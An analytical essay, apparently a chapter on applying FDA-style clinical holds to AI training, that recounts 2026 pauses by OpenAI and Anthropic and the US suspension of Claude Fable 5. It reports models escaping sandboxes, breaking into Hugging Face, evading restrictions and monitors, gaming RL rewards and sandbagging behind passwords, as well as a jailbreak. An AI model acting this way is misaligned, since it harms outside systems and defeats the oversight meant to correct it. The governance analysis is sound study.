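Getting the evidence needed to restart is harder. The clearest way to regain the regulator's confidence is to make new forecasts that prove correct, but a paused run produces no new checkpoints to test them on. A company could predict how the existing checkpoint would do on tests not yet run on it, or train smaller models to show that its forecasting method worked. The regulator could also let training continue to the next checkpoint, then stop it again while the board reviewed the results. This would resemble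 the FDA's example of staggered doses.

If the problem was security, the company might be able to fix it by moving the run to a better protected data centre and reapplying with the revised forecast. But the checkpoint that caused the alarm would already exist, and pausing the run would not stop anyone from stealing it.

Salvador says more about what a company could do if its finished model failed a release requirement. The company could supply more tests or a better argument, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission to use the model in a more limited way. A regulator could adapt some of these options for a paused run.

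### Would companies forecast honestly?

A company could try to avoid a pause by forecasting a more capable model than it expected. Salvador replies that this would cost money, because higher forecasts would bring stricter safety and security requirements, while forecasts that were too low would risk a pause or closer scrutiny. The regulator would also examine the arguments behind each forecast and count results below the forecast range as misses, just like results above it.

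Whether the reply works depends on the costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest forecast carries a 10 percent chance of a pause costing $200 million, for an expected loss of $20 million. Suppose also that an inflated forecast cuts the chance to 2 percent and the expected loss to $4 million. The company would gain by inflating its forecast if the extra safeguards cost less than $16 million. They might cost almost nothing if the company already had a highly secure data centre.

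If the company inflated its forecasts, it would have to put stronger safeguards in place, which would do some good. But the forecasts would then be less useful for showing when the company did not understand its model.

Salvador's reply is weaker against wide tolerance ranges. If the company in the example had forecast a score between 5 and 55 at the first checkpoint, a result of 52 would not have counted as a miss, and the company could have kept the same central forecast and perhaps the same safeguards. Salvador would allow wide ranges for particularly novel models and expects companies to adjust their estimates during training, but those models are also the most likely to surprise everyone. A simple improvement would be to base safeguards on the top of the range, so that greater uncertainty would require stronger safeguards.

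A company could also cheat, since it would run the checkpoint tests itself and could leave bad results out of its reports, as the Pennsylvania gene therapy institute did. Salvador discusses research on models that imitate a weaker model unless someone enters a password. He suggests that inspectors observe some tests and secretly choose others to repeat, and that the law protect employees who report violations. He is unsure whether these measures would prevent fraud, but thinks a company that wanted future approvals would have a strong reason to follow the rules.

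### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Salvador took his threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In August 2024 no known model had reached it. He cites estimates that the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used around 10^25 operations. He also reports that the computing power used in training was growing more than fourfold a year, which would take the largest runs from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. If that trend continued, they had passed the threshold by the spring of 2026.

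A fixed threshold would also become less useful as training becomes more efficient. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, by August 2026 a company could match a 10^26-operation model from 2024 with about an eighth of the computing power, and would not need authorisation to train it.

Lowering the threshold would catch such models but bring in many more companies, because computing power also gets cheaper. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model with the capabilities the threshold implied would cost more than $150 million in 2024 and $1 million by 2028. He suggests letting the regulator adjust the threshold and having several tiers, with only reporting duties at the lowest, but he still counts the problem among the scheme's serious unsolved ones.

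### Checking models before release, or before training

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws more directly on the FDA, particularly its oversight of the riskiest medical devices. It recommends that companies notify a regulator of large training runs, but places approval just before a model goes on the market. It mentions that a power to stop development or sale would encourage companies to provide safety information, but its 16 recommendations include neither a training licence nor a power to pause training.

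The institute mainly compares clinical trials to limited releases, in which a small group uses a model under controlled conditions before the public does. On that comparison, much of training corresponds to the laboratory work before a drug trial, and an FDA hold does not stop that work. The comparison is reasonable if the danger comes from widespread use. It is less convincing for theft and a company's own use of a powerful model, the two pre-release dangers that worry Salvador.

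In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, first online in 2025), Belfield proposes a more gradual route to a training licence. At first, companies would only have to notify the government before a frontier run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips.

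Belfield proposes halting training runs that do not comply with set standards, such as the duty to notify. Auditors could look for undeclared runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with one. Salvador's pause, by contrast, could stop a company that had followed every rule if its model turned out more capable than anyone expected. A regulator could need both kinds of pause, but would probably find Belfield's easier to defend, because it is simpler to prove that a company failed to declare a run than to prove that what it forecasts for an unfinished model is too dangerous to authorise.

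## The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026

Salvador's regulator remained a proposal, but in 2026 two leading US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped parts of their own work on frontier models. They usually did so after their models had taken unauthorised actions, though in one case OpenAI acted because tests suggested that a new model might be unusually dangerous. Most of the pauses resembled partial clinical holds, since they stopped some kinds of work and let others continue. But each company decided for itself when to restart, and most of what the public knows comes from the companies' own posts.

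### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some staff use an unreleased model designed to work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model once published results on a public website, as the task's rules required, although its instructions were to post them only on an internal chat service. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers after a security check had blocked it.

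OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company had resumed limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

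That judgement is debatable. One of the supposedly minor actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. The replay also covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, whereas an FDA reviewer can raise new problems when reading a sponsor's response.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 19 July, the day before that account appeared, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a much larger problem. During internal tests of hacking ability, several models had got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They had broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have.

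The company had missed an earlier chance to stop them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Staff closed one security gap, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. The models were online again by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. Staff had repaired the fault they knew about without understanding the behaviour behind it, and Juno's restart in 2016 went wrong for a similar reason.

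After discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped the tests. In a notice about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also stopped inference (running trained models) in its research clusters wherever frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

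OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to better isolate its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products all continued, so the pause was narrower than the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests. OpenAI later described the pause as covering "certain frontier training", but outsiders can't tell from that phrase how much of its training stopped.

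### Astra and the largest training run

OpenAI based its next pause on test results rather than an incident. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

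The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. Of the 2026 pauses, this one is closest to an FDA hold for missing information, because OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra was Critical.

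Each workload also had a fairly clear way to resume, which was to move to an environment that met the security requirements. As of 18 August, a significant number of workloads had not yet moved, and OpenAI was moving its safety research first. That order makes sense if the research is needed to decide what else can restart.

OpenAI set a much vaguer condition for restarting its largest planned RL run. On 18 August the company said the run would stay on hold while it used smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as intended. It repeated this on 26 August and restarted the run two days later. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the breach, it lasted 39 days.

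According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the held run restarted because the new safety and security requirements were in place. The post also reports encouraging tests. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of attempts at very hard hacking tasks, while Astra never did. These tests were of the version OpenAI was about to release, whereas the held run was for future versions. The results make it more plausible that OpenAI's training methods had improved, but do not show how the next model would behave after a much larger run.

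### The September pause

On 20 September an AI agent, a model using tools to carry out a task by itself, reached another company's chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and, in words quoted by the Press Trust of India, paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

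OpenAI restarted RL training and internal inference on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its main evidence came from tests in which its strongest models tried to break out of its training and testing environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had kept some outside connections after the July breach for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost all of those services.

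OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. This was a better basis for a restart than the one it had published in August, because the company had tried hard to defeat its own safeguards and admitted that it had often succeeded. However, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit but still escape monitoring.

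Stopping all tool use would also prevent tests of containment. OpenAI had to run capable models with tools to find out whether its environments could contain them, and at least some of that testing seems to have happened during the pause. A regulator ordering a similar stop would have to allow such tests under close supervision.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not say what those safeguards would be. This resembles the FDA replacing a full hold with a partial one, except that nobody outside OpenAI has set a condition for lifting the remaining restriction.

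The pause overlapped with a decision not to release a new model. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats the held-back model and the paused training as separate measures. A company that withholds a finished model from customers can still use it or train it further, and a company that pauses training can keep selling its existing products.

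Even so, the shelved release is relevant to the August restart. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Within a month, the company found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not do this reliably. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, and a regulator would probably want new tests as a run progressed.

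### Anthropic's tests and training environments

Anthropic's summer pauses also followed breaches during hacking tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had intentionally given it internet access. In all these cases the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests could measure their full ability.

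Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal hacking tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that both had resumed. For its internal tests, it had built a detector that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and had moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to check the isolation before every test, tell the model explicitly what was off limits, confirm that each task was solvable, and monitor the model as it worked.

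Companies use these tests to learn what their models can do. If a company paused testing for a long time but kept training, its model could become more dangerous while the company knew less about it. The FDA avoids the equivalent mistake by stopping the drug and letting doctors keep examining the patients.

Anthropic also paused part of its training. For several weeks it stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments. An RL environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules used to train a model. Anthropic built a version of its detector for these higher-risk environments that was designed to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. By 31 August most RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were waiting for human review, and others for an updated detector.

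Earlier in the year the company had intervened in training in two other ways. In February it discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to earn rewards by gaming the scoring, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A drug sponsor cannot do the same, because a patient cannot return to their condition before the dose. But returning to a checkpoint undoes only what the model has learned since then, and would not repair a break-in or recover a stolen copy.

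In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after it had started producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring, and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. Anthropic later admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

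### Anthropic's weaker commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. The policy had previously committed Anthropic to stop developing them if it could not guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays reporting by TIME, says Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it both considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The revised policy relies more on published plans, such as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and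 government policy.

The reported reason for the change was that Anthropic could not make such commitments unilaterally. If one developer stops and its rivals do not, equally dangerous models may soon appear anyway, perhaps from less careful companies. This is a serious argument against an indefinite pause by one company, but it is less convincing against a short pause to fix a known fault, because a few weeks' delay sets the company back less and its own faulty safeguards may be the immediate danger.

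The new condition is also weak when several companies are close together, because each can honestly doubt that it is the leader. If all of them had Anthropic's policy, it might not require any of them to stop. Anthropic says it wants the industry to coordinate the pace of development.

The August pauses show that Anthropic was still willing to stop some work after weakening its promise, but not what it would have done in the old policy's hardest case, where it would have had to stop developing more capable models altogether while its rivals continued.

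### The pauses side by side

The table lists the summer and autumn pauses and the earlier restriction on OpenAI's long-running model. Some entries for work that continued are inferred from what each company said it had stopped. METR and Redwood Research, in the last column, are non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI.

| Pause and date | Trigger | Stopped | Continued | Decided by | Stated restart condition | Actual restart | Outside check |
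|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, before July | Model evaded restrictions | Internal use | Work on the model and its safeguards | OpenAI | None published beforehand | Limited use, several weeks before 20 July | None described |
| Tool use in research clusters, late July | Hugging Face breach | Inference with code execution or internet-capable tools | Inference without them | OpenAI | Each workload must be safe to resume | Gradual | METR and Redwood studied the breach |
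| RL training, two weeks after the breach | Hugging Face breach | RL on latest models intended for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | OpenAI | None published beforehand | After two weeks, at smaller scale | Same study of the breach |
| Largest RL run, until 28 August | Breach and early evidence about Astra | One planned run | Smaller runs and tests | OpenAI | Tested safeguards, more evidence of alignment | 28 August | Same study, published 26 August |
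| Astra work, from 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Work below new security requirements | Work that met them | OpenAI | Meet the requirements | Gradual | Outside capability tests planned |
| Tool use by most capable models, from 20 September | Agent reached the internet during training | Training, tests and inference with tools | Work without tools | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October | None described for the restart |
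| Hacking tests, August | Claude models accessed real systems | Outside tests of unreleased models, briefly internal ones | Other kinds of test | Anthropic | None published beforehand | By 31 August | METR review planned |
| Higher-risk RL environments, several weeks in summer | Same incidents | Their use with unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | Anthropic | Manual review or updated detector for those still paused | Mostly by 31 August | METR review planned |

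### How workable the partial stops were

These episodes are good evidence that a developer can pause part of its AI work without stopping the rest. OpenAI chose what to pause based on the model, the size of the run and access to tools, while Anthropic chose by training environment. Both could resume work in stages. A regulator ordering a training hold would therefore have options other than a complete shutdown, provided it knew which workloads a company was running and what each could access.

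That knowledge may be hard to get, because neither company had identified all its high-risk work beforehand. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its frontier RL runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, particularly those run by outsiders. If either company had planned a partial stop in June using its list of dangerous activities, it could easily have left out the activity that caused the trouble.

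The pauses were expensive, though the companies have not published a total. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the breach alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes the lost time, which may matter more to a company racing to release a model.

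OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping individual activities quickly. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This process could take an hour, which is slow for software but much faster than the eight days between the models' entry into Hugging Face's systems and the alert that exposed them.

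OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from the same incident, so they had an advantage they will not have against unfamiliar misbehaviour.

### Restarts judged by the developer

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review of the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI (2026) said it was also working with three outside organisations: METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood published a report on the models' behaviour on 26 August. But they were investigating what had gone wrong, and OpenAI does not say that either group approved the restart of its largest run on 28 August.

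Anthropic restarted with less outside scrutiny. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) notes that the company's independent METR review was still being planned when it announced that testing had resumed. Anthropic's own analysis was also unfinished. For example, it had not yet established whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems they were attacking were real. It could reasonably resume some tests without that answer, since stronger isolation helps either way, but an outside reviewer might have asked for a slower return.

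In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs when they reported on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's case for its October restart relied partly on its monitors, so an independent check should rule out flaws that hide actions from them.

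The September incident, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, showed that the requirements OpenAI considered sufficient in August had not sealed all its training environments. The August restart was not necessarily a mistake, since the later breach was limited and OpenAI has not said that it came from the same run. But OpenAI found many more weaknesses when it tested those environments more aggressively in September, and it could have required such a test before the August restart.

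Juno had to propose a specific change and submit it to the FDA, which could refuse, whereas OpenAI could set a condition as loose as "more evidence of alignment" and decide alone that it had met it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that two days before the October restart, OpenAI was still calling safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe) an "aspirational north star". Still, Juno's restart shows that an outside regulator would not necessarily have done better.

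Both companies also had strong reasons of their own to stop. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's had taken over part of its own research infrastructure. Neither company could safely continue as before, and the pauses with known dates lasted only weeks. None of these pauses tested whether a developer would stop for several months over a danger that fell mainly on other people while a competitor kept training, which would be much harder.

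## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the White House's plan for FDA-style review

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed restrictions that led the company to withdraw the model. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary pauses, this one ended only when the government agreed, 18 days later. The government restricted access to a finished model and did not order Anthropic to stop any training. The episode therefore provides useful evidence about how officials might impose and lift a stop, but little about what halting a training run would involve.

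### From "just like an FDA drug" to voluntary review

The White House was already considering an order on vetting new models because of concern about Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said that models like Mythos should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). This is closer to the FDA's approval of a drug for sale than to a clinical hold, since a drug trial can begin before anyone has proven the drug safe.

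The White House then backed away from the comparison (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*). In late May it abruptly postponed an order it had seemed ready to sign, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the May draft, and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

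Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and decide which models the review should cover, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers would take part voluntarily. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly states that it does not authorize requiring licences or advance clearance for AI models. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, made the same point that day to people who feared an "FDA for AI" (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)).

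Ten days later, with the voluntary system still being designed, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for two models.

### Three days after launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round the safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

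Accounts of how the report reached the government come largely from unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said at least five other companies also called officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

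The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Sacks said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). An unnamed official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours early on 12 June. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat in any detail. If the source's account is right, Anthropic had no realistic chance to fix the flaw.

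The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

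### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but had never used one so broadly.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two authorities Lutnick cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that such users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models,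 according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he did not explain why he thought this likely, and he restricted access for foreigners from every country.

The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown points to three opinions in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, and to a bill in Congress that would extend the bureau's powers to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce might reply that a rival could use enough of those answers to train a similar model. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules don't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States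 as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Before the letter became public, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible", especially for the weights, though ordinary users never receive them. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the restrictions a week later.

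### How the suspension ended

Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. They cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible with current models, and Anthropic still thought they probably were when the suspension ended. If the accounts are correct, the government must have accepted weaker safeguards than officials had wanted.

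On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list. Fable 5 stayed offline. This order of release makes more sense if officials were worried about who could use the models than if they were worried about the jailbreak. They could vet a list of organisations but not the general public, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 to begin with.

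Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

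Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier alone doesn't explain why the government changed its mind, and the promises about future models may have mattered as much.

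It is also unclear how much danger the suspension averted. Sacks claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operational. Anthropic said every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was given the Amazon report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. The government has not published a technical reply.

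Officials could still have reasonably worried that a minor bypass might lead to a serious one. Commerce might have defended its order the way the FDA defends a hold for missing information, but the FDA would have had to tell the sponsor what was missing.

### The suspension and a clinical hold compared

| | Clinical hold | Fable 5 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Listed in FDA regulations | General export rules, with no published standard for judging an AI model |
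| Written reasons | A brief explanation at once, then a letter within 30 days | A same-day letter naming a risk of diversion, without supporting facts |
| Named deficiencies | Specific problems and the steps required | None in the letter, according to Anthropic, which received evidence of a jailbreak only verbally |
| Response deadline | The FDA must answer a complete response within 30 days | None announced; the restriction applied "until further notice" |
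| Release test | Correct the deficiencies or otherwise satisfy the FDA | None announced |
| Appeal | Informal meetings and formal dispute resolution | No appeal reported; Anthropic negotiated and a customer sued |

Anthropic did fare better than drug sponsors in some respects. It received its letter the same day, and its suspension ended sooner than any of the holds in the FDA's pilot study. But Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and could reach senior officials by phone. A smaller developer relying on private negotiation might have waited much longer.

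The lack of named deficiencies was the most serious gap. Without a list, a company can't know when it has answered every concern, so a deadline for the government's reply has no natural starting point. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce for much of what an FDA hold letter would contain. They requested the factual basis for the decision, the criteria and timetable for restoring access, and the name of whoever would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. Kessler told Congress in July that an "is informed" letter did not require an interagency review.

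### Ad hoc and statutory stops

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this informal system may be worse than formal FDA-style licensing, which it also opposes as deeply flawed. It says an agency with powers set by Congress would at least have to base its decisions on specific risks, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. Cato says nobody knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to release or what would have made it safe enough. A government with such vague standards could easily punish a company it disliked.

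Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, though Sacks denied any connection. Hegseth's reaction doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but Commerce could have made that suspicion easier to test by explaining why it restricted only Anthropic's models.

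A statutory process would not necessarily be as open as Cato suggests. The FDA's holds have a clear basis in law, yet the agency usually keeps its hold letters confidential. Sponsors are protected mainly because they receive the reasons for a hold. A statutory system could also delay every new model, whereas the June order affected one company for less than three weeks.

But the order put pressure on other developers too. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the voluntary process. Four weeks after Trump signed an order disclaiming any approval requirement, even Lutnick described the government's work on Fable 5 as an effort to "analyze and approve" it (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Developers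 therefore have good reason to act as if they need permission, but they do not know how to get it.

The government's best argument is that it may have to act before it can settle the facts. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious choice if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, with the technical merits assessed later. A foreign intelligence service that had used the model to find a flaw in a power grid would still know about the flaw after the model went offline. The government can also justify secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers and explaining who might use it could expose intelligence sources.

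These are good reasons to skip a hearing beforehand and to keep details from the public, but much weaker ones for not telling Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report, what the deficiencies were, or for setting no deadline once the models were offline. Congress could let officials order an immediate, confidential stop, then require them to give the company a written list of problems within days and answer its response by a fixed date. Anthropic has said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process. The company has an obvious interest in limiting officials' discretion, but the FDA has worked under similar limits for decades and can still stop a clinical trial by telephone.

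## What a hold on AI training would stop, and on what grounds

A clinical hold stops people from receiving a drug but lets the company keep making it and studying it in the laboratory. Training a model looks more like making a drug than giving it to people. A regulator copying the FDA would therefore need a reason to treat at least some training as exposure that could hurt somebody.

The proposals in bills and papers for letting governments pause AI training do not give an AI equivalent for each of the FDA's grounds for a hold. The exposure test, grounds and partial holds described here are therefore hypothetical, except for the elements credited to a specific bill or paper.

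### When training can hurt someone

The clearest case for a hold is reinforcement learning (RL) in which the model can reach live systems. If the model's tools connect to the internet, it can damage other people's computers during training just as it could after release. One of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot during training in September 2026. The Hugging Face breach began in a test rather than a training run, but a training environment with the same weaknesses could have allowed a similar one.

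Isolating the training environment protects outsiders only if the isolation works. A regulator could presume that RL with tools exposes outsiders until the developer shows that its environments contain the model. The developer would then bear the burden of producing evidence, as the sponsor does under the drug rules.

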